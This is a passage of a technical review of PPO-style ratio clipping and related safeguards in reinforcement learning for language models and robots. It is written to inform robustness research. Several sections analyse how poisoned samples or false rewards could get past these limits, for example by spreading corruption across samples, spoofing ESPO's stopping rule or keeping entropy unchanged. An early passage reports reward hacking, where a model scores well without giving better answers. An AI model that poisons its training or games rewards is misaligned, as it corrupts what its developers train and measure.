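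Those win rates come from step 150. Qi and colleagues report that later versions did worse on AlpacaEval and attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the model had found ways to score well without giving better answers. DPPO also raised this imperfect learned reward faster than GRPO did. By step 450, the reward had risen from 51.3 to 70.3 with DPPO and from 36.7 to 45.2 with GRPO.

The other half of the critique, that PPO is too lenient with common tokens, has less support. In four of the five large setups, the total-variation version of DPPO used δ = 0.2, which corresponds to a clip range of 1 ± 0.2/π_old. This range is never narrower than 1 ± 0.2, so DPPO was more lenient than GRPO on falling probabilities for every token. Qi and colleagues' example of a dangerous change that PPO allows is a token falling from 0.99 to 0.80, but that drop of 0.19 is within DPPO's limit too. The version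 that uses KL divergence is stricter on common tokens. With its threshold of 0.05, a token that starts at 0.9 loses its gradient when its probability falls to about 0.78, instead of 0.72. Both versions beat GRPO, so loosening the limit on rare tokens may explain most of the gain.

Another of their experiments tested which gradients make training collapse. Starting from an algorithm without clipping, they turned off the gradient only for samples with a negative advantage whose token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This kept training stable, though it affected at most 0.5% of all samples. Turning off only those whose probability had fallen by at least 0.8 was not enough. Large falls in the probability of common tokens therefore do seem to cause damage. But PPO's ordinary lower limit of 0.8 on the ratio would have turned off these gradients too, because a token whose probability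 has fallen by at least 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5.

The simple version of DPPO also has the weakness that Wang and colleagues' theorem identifies. In the three-action example, the sampled action's probability doesn't change, so the simple version measures no divergence. The version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens would detect the change. The two versions performed about equally well in Qi and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that changes in the probabilities of unsampled tokens rarely matter in ordinary training. The comparison is weaker evidence about training with an adversary, who could look for such changes.

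The follow-up paper compares five methods in six settings, including some with low-precision arithmetic that makes training harder, and reports more mixed results. GRPO was often unstable. The surrogate objective without any limit did well in some settings, sometimes better than methods with a limit, but lost performance in three of the six. In the worst of these, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 25% to 17%. The paper's own method, DRPO, replaces DPPO's switch with a penalty on the squared change in probability. The penalty gradually shrinks the gradient as a token approaches the limit and reverses it beyond the limit, which pulls back tokens whose probability has changed too much. A version that applied the penalty only beyond DPPO's limit did about as well, so pulling tokens back seems to account for most of the improvement.

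### Entropy as a measure of the whole distribution

*Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses unsampled actions. In its example, the probabilities of four actions go from (0.85, 0, 0.15, 0) to (0.82, 0.064, 0.07, 0.046). The first action, which was sampled, has a ratio of 0.96, well within the clip range, but the distribution's entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.67.

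Their method keeps PPO's clipping and adds a second test, which divides the current policy's entropy in a state by the old policy's and drops the sample if the ratio is outside 0.95 to 1.05. In their runs, ordinary clipping turned off 0.02% of tokens, while the entropy test removed 20.29%. Even so, the models did slightly better. Adding the test to DAPO, the GRPO variant with a raised upper limit, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on three mathematics competitions from 62.0 to 62.1, from 45.9 to 48.4 and from 27.4 to 28.7. It also made entropy and gradients steadier during training.

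Entropy covers every action, but it measures only how evenly the probability is spread. If two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 swap probabilities, the entropy stays the same, although the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.8. The test also ignores the sign of the advantage, so it can drop samples that would have pulled the policy back. An attacker who wants to replace one confident answer with another could leave the entropy almost the same at the end as at the start, though it would probably change in between.

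### From tokens to whole responses

Even if every token's ratio stays in range, the probability of a whole response can change enormously, because it is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if the probability of each token in a 100-token response goes from 0.8 to 0.96, every ratio is 1.2, exactly at the limit. The probability of the response rises from about two in ten billion to 1.7%, a factor of about 80 million.

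That ratio exaggerates the change, as a rare token's ratio does. Only 1.7% of the probability has moved to this response. A lemma from Qi and colleagues bounds the change over all responses. The total variation between two distributions over whole responses is at most the sum of the expected total variations at each token. If the expected total variation is 0.001 at each token, the total over 100 tokens is at most 0.1. If it is 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation can never exceed 1.

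Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a GRPO variant from 2025, clips whole responses instead of tokens. With T tokens in response *y* to prompt *x*, its ratio is

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The exponent turns the product into a geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps long responses from producing extremely large values. In the example, s is 1.2 rather than 80 million. All the tokens in a response then keep or lose their gradients together, which suits a reward for the whole response.

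But the mean can stay close to 1 even when individual tokens change a lot. If half the tokens have become 1.5 times as likely and the other half have become less likely by the same factor, s is 1. A single token with a ratio of 100 in a response of 1,000 tokens raises s to only 1.005. A clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 would therefore have almost no effect, and sequence-level clipping needs a much narrower one. Su and colleagues found that sequence-level clipping with GSPO's recommended settings clipped about 15% of tokens. Their entropy test, combined with token-level clipping, scored higher on both competitions they used to compare the two methods.

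The same multiplication occurs when several agents act at once, such as a team of robots with separate policies. If the agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. With ten agents at a ratio of 1.2 each, the joint ratio is 6.2. Keeping the joint ratio at 1.2 would require each agent to stay below about 1.018. The total variation of the joint policy is at most the sum of the agents' total variations, so larger teams need a tighter limit on each agent to keep the same bound on the team's change.

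### The case for the per-token ratio

PPO's ratio needs just one stored probability per sample, whereas an exact divergence over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000. Qi and colleagues limited their richer approximation to 20 tokens because the software that generated the responses could return no more. Sun and colleagues, who argue against clipping, acknowledge that it scales to large problems because it avoids computing KL divergence, and that it performed better than the KL penalty in the original PPO experiments. The simple version of DPPO also avoids the extra storage and computation, since it uses the same two probabilities as the ratio but subtracts them instead of dividing.

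Averaging over a whole batch also reduces the noise from single ratios, so the average of |ratio − 1| is a reasonable estimate of twice the average total variation between the old and new policies. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how far performance can fall that depends only on this average. Their algorithm drops clipping and instead stops training on the batch once the average passes a threshold. They report that it significantly outperformed PPO on many simulated control tasks.

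Ratios also matter for a reason unrelated to total variation, because a sample's ratio is its weight in the surrogate objective. If a token is sampled once and its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.2, that single observation gets a weight of 2,000. Cai and colleagues note that clipping limits the variance from such samples but largely ignores them. Qi and colleagues kept a safeguard of this kind in their large runs, capping the ratio's effect as a multiplier at 5.

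## Whether ratios stay inside the clip range during training

The clip range can restrain a policy only if the ratios stay inside it, and in PPO many of them don't. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a policy update. After that, it only stops a sample's own gradient from moving its ratio further outside the range.

### The first gradient step

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that clipping does not affect the first gradient step of a policy update, because every ratio is still 1. How far that step moves the policy depends on the optimiser and the steepness of the surrogate objective, not on ε.

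For example, take a policy with two actions and an adjustable score, called a logit, for each. An action's probability is *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity for both actions. Both logits start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The batch contains one sample of left with an advantage of 1, and the learning rate is 1. The gradient is 0.5 for left's logit and −0.5 for right's, so the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of left rises to 0.73. Its ratio is already 1.46, well past the limit of 1.2. Other advantages give these results:

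| Advantage of the sample | Probability of left after one step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | almost 2 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 |

A ratio of 2 is the highest possible here, because the old probability was 0.5. From the second gradient step on, clipping sets the sample's gradient to zero in all four cases, but that doesn't undo the first step. In the last case, the policy now chooses left about once in 22,000 tries. If the advantage of −10 was false, the next batches will hardly ever contain a sample that could correct it.

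Real learning rates are much smaller, typically 0.0003 for simulated robots and 0.000001 for language models. But a network has thousands or billions of parameters that all change at once, so a small learning rate doesn't guarantee a small change in the probabilities. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that this dependence on the optimiser is one reason PPO is so sensitive to its learning rate and momentum. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a single gradient step on one outlying sample moved a policy off a narrow reward peak.

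### Training with one gradient step per batch

If training takes only one gradient step on each batch, clipping has no effect. The current policy is still identical to the old policy when the gradient is computed, so every ratio is 1, and the updated policy then becomes the old policy for the next batch.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested what happens then. They used GRPO without a reference penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each batch held 128 prompts with eight responses each.

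They first tested the ratio's two roles separately, using two gradient steps per batch. One version of GRPO kept the on/off rule but did not multiply the gradient by the ratio. Another kept the multiplier but never turned a gradient off. Over 300 training steps, the first version did almost as well as ordinary GRPO, and the second became unstable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* had also found that the on/off rule provides the stability. Each gradient step used a different half of the batch, so clipping could affect only the second half, after only a single step had moved the policy. Removing clipping still destabilised training.

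Dropping the multiplier was also harmless in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But Dr. GRPO also stayed stable without clipping. Its final reward was 0.74 in the full version, 0.71 without the multiplier and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to smaller steps. In a group of eight with one wrong answer, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, while Dr. GRPO gives it −0.875. Training therefore seems to need a limit more when its gradient steps are larger.

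With one gradient step per batch, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed within an 800-step run, when the policy was far from its starting model. Even with a reference penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the reward fell to zero around step 900 of a longer run. GRPO also got sharply worse late in one-step training when a different model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems.

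Testing only one penalty strength gives weak evidence about reference penalties in general. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained with two gradient steps per batch, without ratios or clipping. Training collapsed after 120 to 180 steps, but a strong enough penalty stabilised it.

Stale samples can't explain the collapse in one-step training, because there are none. Zhang and colleagues blame responses that the model is already confident in. They prove that changing a token's probability *p* by a small amount *d* changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

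$$\frac{d^2}{2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

A change of 0.001 therefore costs about 25 times as much KL divergence at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5.

This argument holds the change in probability fixed, but a gradient step doesn't. Raising a token's logit by a small fixed amount changes its probability by only p(1 − p) times that amount, so the resulting KL divergence is smallest when p is near 0 or 1, whereas the argument only works if it is largest there. Zhang and colleagues reply that Adam, the optimiser they use, rescales small gradients, so confident tokens can still move. This only partly answers the objection, because Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, which combines all the tokens in the batch, rather than each token's gradient.

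Their experiments support the explanation better than the theorem does. They built likelihood-gated policy optimisation (LGPO), which computes no ratios and drops every response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86 under the current policy. LGPO remained stable in one-step training. With four gradient steps per batch, it roughly matched GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with the larger model, averaging 26.0% to GRPO's 25.5%. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so it matters which responses are dropped.

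Dropping only the confident responses with a positive advantage also led to collapse, which suggests that penalising confident answers contributes to it. Wrong answers often contain sound steps that the model had already learned, and GRPO penalises those too. If this explanation is right, falsely marking confident, correct answers as wrong could destabilise training quickly, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test corrupted rewards.

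LGPO's threshold has to be chosen carefully, so LGPO is not a drop-in replacement for clipping. Training collapsed early with a looser threshold. With a tighter one, the reward levelled off lower and training still became unstable later. It is also unclear whether the results hold for models with more than 3 billion parameters.

### How a clipped sample keeps moving

With several gradient steps per batch, clipping does turn gradients off, but a clipped sample's ratio can still change, because other samples move the parameters that it depends on. Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues gives the condition under which this pushes the ratio further out. Let *g* be the gradient of the clipped objective over all the samples. A small step of size β along *g* changes one sample's ratio by about

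$$r(\theta+\beta g)-r(\theta)\;\approx\;\beta\,\langle g,\nabla_\theta r\rangle$$

The inner product in angle brackets is positive when *g* points broadly in the direction that raises the ratio. If the inner product has the same sign as the sample's advantage, any small enough step moves the ratio further beyond its limit.

Suppose a single parameter θ, starting at 0, controls the policy in two states. The probability of choosing left is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) in the first state and 1/(1 + e^(−θ/2)) in the second, so the second state responds half as strongly to θ. The batch contains a sample of left from each state, both with positive advantages. Small gradient steps raise θ to 0.41, where the first state's ratio reaches 1.2 and its sample stops contributing a gradient. The second state's ratio is only 1.10, so its sample continues to raise θ, up to 0.81. By then the first state's ratio is 1.38.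 If the second state responded only a tenth as strongly to θ, the first state's ratio would reach 1.97.

Wang and colleagues checked the condition on a million samples from their benchmark tasks and found that it held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. In the remaining cases, a small step along the gradient would have left the ratio roughly where it was or moved it back toward the clip range.

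Momentum has a similar effect. Optimisers such as Adam follow a running average of recent gradients, which still contains the contributions a sample made before it reached its limit. A common setting keeps 90% of the average at each gradient step. If the gradient were steady and then became zero, the leftover average would move the parameters about as far as nine more ordinary steps.

The action in a poisoned sample can therefore keep gaining probability after clipping sets that sample's gradient to zero, because other samples, poisoned or clean, still raise it when they favour similar actions in similar states.

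How strongly samples affect each other depends on the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from a state before choosing an action. If different states have nearly the same features, a gradient step for one state changes the policy in all of them. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) examined this in PPO on Atari games and simulated robots. It found that the features became less varied during training, and that this and the failure of the trust region made each other worse until performance collapsed. Penalizing changes in the features reduced the problem.

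### How far ratios go on simulated robots

Wang and colleagues recorded the ratio of every sample in the batch at the end of each policy update on their six robotics tasks, with ε = 0.2. On three of the tasks, over 30% of the ratios were outside the clip range. The largest ratios rose above 4 on nearly every task. The largest KL divergence in any sampled state also grew during training. With ε = 0.6 or no clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences were much larger, so clipping did limit the policy updates even though it didn't keep the ratios in range.

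Engstrom and colleagues compared the largest ratio with the average change in the policy. They trained a simulated humanoid robot with TRPO, PPO, and a bare version of PPO without the extra features of standard implementations, each with a learning rate chosen for good performance. In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio was consistently above 1 + ε, but the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed well below TRPO's limit of 0.07. The results were similar on states not used in training.

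These findings are compatible, because even a small, uniform change in a policy puts many ratios outside the clip range. Suppose the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian policy shifts by a fifth of its standard deviation in every state. The KL divergence is only 0.02, but about 31% of the samples have a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2, and the largest ratio among 2,048 samples is typically about 2. At a KL divergence of 0.07, the largest ratio is typically about 3.4. The share of ratios outside the clip range and the largest ratio are therefore poor signs, on their own, that a policy update has gone wrong.

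The results on Ant, a four-legged robot, are stronger evidence that ratios leave the clip range. Sun and colleagues trained it with several values of ε and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. The best returns came with ε = 0.1, which sets a clip range of 0.9 to 1.1, but the ratios in that run ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. At the low end, a single policy update had made an action about 150 times less likely. More epochs per batch widened the spread, and they describe the growth as unbounded. Clipping also failed to keep the ratios in range when the learning rate was constant.

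The shape of a Gaussian probably explains why the low ratios are more extreme than the high ones. If the standard deviation halves, the density at the mean only doubles, but the density three original standard deviations away falls by a factor of more than 300,000.

Far fewer samples leave the range in language-model training. In Liu and Chen's runs, for example, only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2. Language-model training usually uses much lower learning rates and only a few gradient steps per batch, so the ratios drift less.

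### Rollback

Wang and colleagues' first remedy is to reverse the gradient past the limit instead of turning it off. For a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, their rollback method replaces PPO's constant term with

$$\big[(1+\alpha)(1+\varepsilon)-\alpha r\big]\hat A$$

where α sets the strength of the pull. With an advantage of 1, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the term peaks at 1.2 when the ratio reaches 1.2 and falls to 1.17 at a ratio of 1.3. The sample then pushes its own ratio back, with 0.3 times the slope that it had before the limit. The pull grows with the advantage, so a poisoned sample with an inflated advantage also gets a stronger pull back once it has crossed the limit.

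Rollback reduced the share of ratios outside the range and the size of the largest ratios. It clearly improved performance on four of the six robotics tasks, but did not improve it significantly on Atari games. Wang and colleagues suggest that enforcing the ratio limit more strictly makes it harder for a policy to learn good actions it rarely takes.

The last of their three methods, Truly PPO, therefore measures KL divergence instead. If the KL divergence at a sample's state exceeds a threshold and the sample's ratio has moved in the favoured direction, the objective subtracts a multiple of that divergence. Most of the robotics runs used a threshold of 0.03 and a multiple of 5. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, Truly PPO reached a score of 3,000 after 244,000 time steps, while PPO took 454,000. Its average reward over the last 40% of training was 4,085, compared with 3,276 for PPO. On Swimmer,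 Truly PPO scored 94, slightly below PPO's 100.

Wang and colleagues also prove that maximising an idealised version of this objective never makes the policy worse. The proof uses the largest KL divergence in any state and sets the multiple to C, the constant that made TRPO's original bound impractical. The runs that produced these results used a multiple of 5, which is nowhere near C, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

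### Early stopping

Sun and colleagues propose early stopping policy optimisation (ESPO) as an alternative to clipping. After every epoch, ESPO averages |ratio − 1| over the batch and stops training on that batch if the average exceeds 0.25, which corresponds to an average total variation of about 0.125. Otherwise it continues for up to 20 epochs.

ESPO beat PPO by a wide margin on four simulated robots, including Ant and the humanoid, and on three harder humanoid tasks from another benchmark, with five random seeds per task. On several of these robots, PPO plateaued early while ESPO kept improving. Some of the benefit comes from stopping early rather than from dropping the clipping rule. When Sun and colleagues kept clipping and added a stopping rule based on KL divergence, PPO also improved considerably on four tasks, and its ratios stayed well bounded on the four tasks for which they show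 ratios.

ESPO's threshold limits the average of |ratio − 1|, which suits ordinary training better than training on poisoned data. If 20 poisoned samples in a batch of 2,048 reach a ratio of 20 while the rest stay near 1, the average is about 0.19 and training continues. PPO would have turned off the gradients of those samples at a ratio of 1.2. ESPO also stops training for all samples at once, so an attacker who pushes a few ratios high enough can end training on a batch before the policy has learned much from the clean samples.

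The distributed version of ESPO has another weakness. Each computer calculates the average for its own data, and training stops only when the smallest of these averages exceeds the threshold. Sun and colleagues chose the smallest because it worked better than the alternatives they tried. But if one computer falsely reported an average of zero, the stopping rule would never trigger, and the others would train for the full 20 epochs without clipping.

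### Simple Policy Optimization

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, keep a separate limit for each sample but replace the clipping switch with a smooth penalty. In their method, SPO, the term for each sample is

$$r\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\varepsilon}(r-1)^2$$

The term peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε for a negative one, whatever the size of the advantage. With an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, its slope is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −1 at 1.4. A sample's effect on its ratio therefore weakens gradually as the ratio approaches the limit, then reverses beyond it, moving the ratio back. DRPO, the language-model method that penalises squared changes in probability, uses the same idea.

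Xie and colleagues compared SPO with PPO on six robotics tasks, using policy networks with three and seven layers and five random seeds. The table gives the average return near the end of training. The number in brackets is the largest batch average of |ratio − 1| over the whole run.

| Task | PPO, 3 layers | SPO, 3 layers | PPO, 7 layers | SPO, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,323 (0.23) | 4,911 (0.10) | 1,003 (548) | 4,673 (0.19) |
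| HalfCheetah | 4,550 (0.23) | 3,602 (0.09) | 2,242 (1,675) | 5,307 (0.19) |
| Hopper | 1,119 (0.16) | 1,480 (0.07) | 976 (113) | 1,508 (0.19) |
| Humanoid | 795 (3,690) | 2,870 (0.18) | 614 (2,412) | 4,770 (0.19) |
| HumanoidStandup | 143,909 (2,547) | 152,379 (0.18) | 92,850 (4,019) | 176,929 (0.19) |
| Walker2d | 3,352 (0.17) | 2,870 (0.07) | 1,111 (998) | 3,008 (0.16) |

SPO's average never went above 0.2, while PPO's reached the hundreds or thousands in eight of its twelve settings. On fresh data, the expected average can't exceed 2, because it is twice the total variation. An average of 3,690 therefore means a few samples had enormous ratios, at least one of them above 3,690.

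In the four settings where PPO's average stayed below 0.25, it scored higher than SPO in three, so tighter control of the ratios was not an advantage in itself. SPO clearly won only where PPO had failed to limit its ratios. Those failures also depend on the training setup. Xie and colleagues' three-layer PPO averaged 795 on the humanoid after 10 million time steps. Wang and colleagues' PPO, with a different implementation and settings, reached 5,000 on its version of the task after about 7 million, and Engstrom and colleagues' PPO kept its mean KL divergence small on the same robot. The comparison with SPO shows that PPO can completely fail to limit its ratios when nothing else in the setup restrains them, but it probably overstates SPO's advantage over a well-tuned PPO.

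SPO is even more vulnerable than PPO to false negative advantages, because its gradient pushes a rising ratio back down more strongly. With an advantage of −1, a ratio of 5 and ε = 0.2, the slope of SPO's term is −21, compared with −1 in PPO, so if the negative advantage is false, SPO pushes a useful action down 21 times as hard.

SPO's penalty has zero slope at a ratio of 1, so SPO takes the same first gradient step as PPO. Rollback doesn't change the first step either, because no sample has passed a limit yet, and ESPO makes its first check only after a full epoch. With one gradient step per batch, all of these methods reduce to the plain policy gradient.

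## Other limits that act on the same update

Ratio clipping is one of several operations that stand between a false reward and a change in the policy. In a typical implementation of PPO, they come in this order:

| Operation | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| Reward clipping | The size of a single reward |
| Advantage normalisation | The size of a single advantage |
| Ratio clipping | How long a sample keeps its own gradient |
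| Gradient-norm clipping | The length of the whole gradient in one gradient step |
| Adam | How far each parameter moves in one gradient step |
| Learning-rate decay | How far the parameters can move late in training |

Only ratio clipping depends on how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The other limits act on rewards, gradients or parameters, so they also apply to the first gradient step of a policy update, when ratio clipping has no effect.

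### Reward clipping

Engstrom and colleagues list nine features of OpenAI's standard PPO code that the 2017 PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. One divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. Another clips rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.

Clipping rewards to between −10 and 10 reduces a false reward of a million to 10. But the limit applies to each reward separately, so an attacker who controls the rewards at many time steps can still produce a large total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 at every step of a long episode adds up to nearly 1,000. Clipping also doesn't change false rewards that are already within the range, such as a 1 from a checker that should have given 0 for a wrong answer.

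### What normalisation does to one extreme reward

Most implementations of PPO then normalise the advantages. They subtract the mean μ of the batch or minibatch and divide by its standard deviation σ:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

GRPO does the same with the rewards in a group. The result can't exceed √(N − 1), where N is the number of samples. If one sample deviates from the mean by *d*, the other N − 1 deviations must add up to −*d*, because all the deviations add up to zero. The squares of those N − 1 deviations add up to at least d²/(N − 1). The sum of all the squares, Nσ², is therefore at least d²N/(N − 1), so d/σ is at most √(N − 1). The limit is about 7.9 in a batch of 64 and 2.65 in a group of eight. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by N − 1 instead of N and lowers the limit for eight to about 2.5.

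The cap protects the honest samples less than it seems to. Suppose a batch has 63 honest advantages with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, plus one false advantage. Normalisation changes them as follows:

| False advantage, before | False advantage, after | Honest +1, after | Honest −1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.53 | −0.73 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

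As the false advantage grows, the gap between the normalised advantages of good and bad honest actions shrinks towards zero. In the last row, even the good actions have a slightly negative advantage. Normalised advantages always add up to zero, so the one false sample in that row weighs as much as the other 63 combined. Normalisation limits the false sample's effect on the update, but it also removes nearly all the learning signal from the honest samples.

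An attacker can get around the cap by corrupting more samples. If *k* samples in a batch of *N* share the same extreme value, each has a weight of at most √((N − k)/k), but their total weight can reach √(k(N − k)). In a batch of 64, one false sample can have a weight of 7.9, while eight can have 2.65 each and 21 together.

Normalisation also enlarges small differences. If seven of the eight responses in a GRPO group get a reward of 0 and the last gets a false reward of 0.01, its advantage is about 2.65, the same as it would be with a false reward of a million.

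### Gradient-norm clipping

Gradient-norm clipping shortens the gradient *g* if its length exceeds a limit *c*:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

Gradient-norm clipping limits the length of the gradient, measured across all parameters at once, and OpenAI's code sets the limit to 0.5. It shrinks a longer gradient to that length without changing its direction, whereas ratio clipping removes individual samples from the gradient.

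Gradient-norm clipping shortens the gradient but keeps its direction, so a poisoned sample that dominates before clipping still dominates afterward. Suppose the honest samples contribute a gradient of length 0.3, and a poisoned sample adds one of length 4 at a right angle to it. The total length is about 4.01, so a limit of 0.5 scales both parts by about 0.125. The poisoned part then has length 0.499 and the honest part 0.037.

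### Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for PPO, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. At the default settings, each gradient step updates them and then moves the parameter:

$$m\leftarrow 0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow 0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2,\qquad \text{step}=\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}$$

Here η is the learning rate. (The full rule also corrects both averages early in training and adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If every gradient becomes 1,000 times larger, *m* and √*v* do too, so the step stays the same. Under a steady gradient of any size, a parameter moves by one learning rate per gradient step.

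A sudden spike has a slightly larger effect, because *m* reacts faster than *v*. If a spike of size G is much larger than all earlier gradients, *m* becomes 0.1G and √*v* becomes √0.001 × G. G cancels when one is divided by the other, so the step is about 3.2 times the learning rate (0.1/√0.001) however large the spike is.

The spike still affects later steps in two ways. Most of it remains in *m*, so the parameter keeps moving, by about 32 learning rates in total if later gradients are negligible. It also stays in *v* for much longer. After a spike 1,000 times the usual size, √*v* is about 32 times its usual value, so clean gradients move the parameter about 32 times less than before. √*v* then takes about 1,400 gradient steps to halve, or more than four policy updates at 320 gradient steps each. A single extreme sample can therefore slow learning from clean data long after its batch is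 gone.

Gradient-norm clipping reduces both after-effects because it shortens the spike before Adam averages it. If gradients usually have a norm of 0.25, a limit of 0.5 caps spikes at twice the usual size. A limit low enough to shorten nearly every gradient does less, since Adam mostly cancels a change that affects all gradients alike. For the same reason, an attacker gains little by making every gradient larger. The attacker's influence depends on the share of the gradient that comes from poisoned samples.

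### The learning rate and its decay

With Adam, the learning rate sets the scale of every parameter's movement. Many implementations reduce it to zero during training. If the decay is linear, the first tenth of training accounts for 19% of the summed learning rate and the last tenth for 1%. Late poisoned data can therefore move the policy much less than early poisoned data, although clean data has more time to correct early damage.

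Learning-rate decay may also explain a difference that Engstrom and colleagues found on the humanoid robot between standard PPO and their bare version, which has a fixed learning rate. Both versions clip the ratio, but the KL divergence between successive policies tended to rise throughout training with the bare version. With standard PPO, it peaked about halfway through training and then fell.

In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) adjusted the size of policy updates independently of the clip range. They let PPO finish an update, then multiplied the total parameter change by a factor they call the outer learning rate. Ordinary PPO uses a factor of 1. If PPO had raised the probability of one action in a two-action policy from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.6 would raise it to about 0.66 instead, increasing the probability ratio from 1.2 to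 1.31.

They first tuned ordinary PPO heavily, with 600 trials for each of 14 tasks, and then tested factors from 0.1 to 4. The best factor for a single task ranged from 0.5 to 2.3. With a separate factor for each task, scores rose by 5% to 10% on simulated robots and on a set of puzzle and planning problems, but not on simplified Atari games, where performance dropped quickly with factors above 1. Using one factor for a whole set of tasks gave no significant gain. These results show that a policy can sometimes move safely well past the point where clipping stopped it, at least when the rewards are accurate. When the rewards are false, a factor above 1 increases the damage, because it enlarges the update after every other limit has been applied.

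### Heavy-tailed gradients

Extreme samples also occur without an attacker. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, argue that PPO's clips mainly serve to control such samples. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls only as a power of their size, far more slowly than in a Gaussian.

They trained PPO on eight simulated robotics tasks with 30 random seeds each, and recorded the length of every sample's gradient in minibatches of 64. Their main measure was kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. They report its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a Gaussian. With 64 samples, the fourth root can't exceed about 2.8, even if one gradient is a million times longer than the rest, so it is more useful for showing trends than for measuring how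 extreme the outliers are.

At the first gradient step of each policy update, the tails of the gradient distribution grew heavier as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the trend, so the heavier tails came from the advantages. Most of the outliers were negative advantages, while the distribution of positive advantages stayed close to Gaussian. Garg and colleagues infer that the critic overestimates the value of states in which the policy then acts badly.

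To study later gradient steps, they used a version of PPO without ratio clipping, gradient-norm clipping or a clip on changes in the critic's predictions. The tails of the policy's gradients grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, especially early in training. Dividing by the probability ratio removed this growth. For Gaussian policies there is a simple reason. If the new policy's standard deviation is larger than the old one's, the ratio has a heavy tail whose power is

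$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2-\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}$$

A smaller α means a heavier tail, and the variance of the ratio is infinite when α is below 2. Increasing the standard deviation by 10% gives an α of about 5.8, and increasing it by 50% gives 1.8.

Applying PPO's clips to these gradients removed much of the growth in the tails but did not reduce the outliers among the advantages. When Garg and colleagues added a limit on negative advantages, tuned separately for each task, PPO improved on five of the eight tasks. Extreme negative advantages therefore harm training even when nobody has planted them, and because they occur naturally, planted ones are harder to recognise.

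Their alternative to the three clips was a robust average. It splits the 64 samples into eight blocks, averages the gradient within each block, and takes the geometric median of the eight averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. On seven of the eight tasks, this scored significantly better than the version without clips and close to standard PPO, though it did not beat PPO.

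Garg and colleagues did not test false rewards, but such rewards can't move a geometric median arbitrarily far as long as more than half of the block averages are clean. Three poisoned samples in a minibatch can corrupt at most three blocks, so their influence stays bounded however extreme they are. Four poisoned samples in four different blocks, only 6% of the minibatch, are enough to break that guarantee.

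### The dispute over whether clipping is needed

Engstrom and colleagues argue that PPO owes more to its unadvertised extras than to ratio clipping. They first trained two simulated robots with all 16 combinations of four extras. Reward scaling, learning-rate decay and a particular way of initialising the network each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three for its best scores. They then compared whole algorithms, with at least 80 trained policies behind each average:

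| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without ratio clipping, with tuned extras | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| PPO with ratio clipping only | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

They conclude that PPO can perform well without clipping. The results support this for Hopper and Humanoid, where the 95% confidence intervals with and without clipping overlap. On Walker2d the intervals don't overlap, and the score without clipping is 13% lower.

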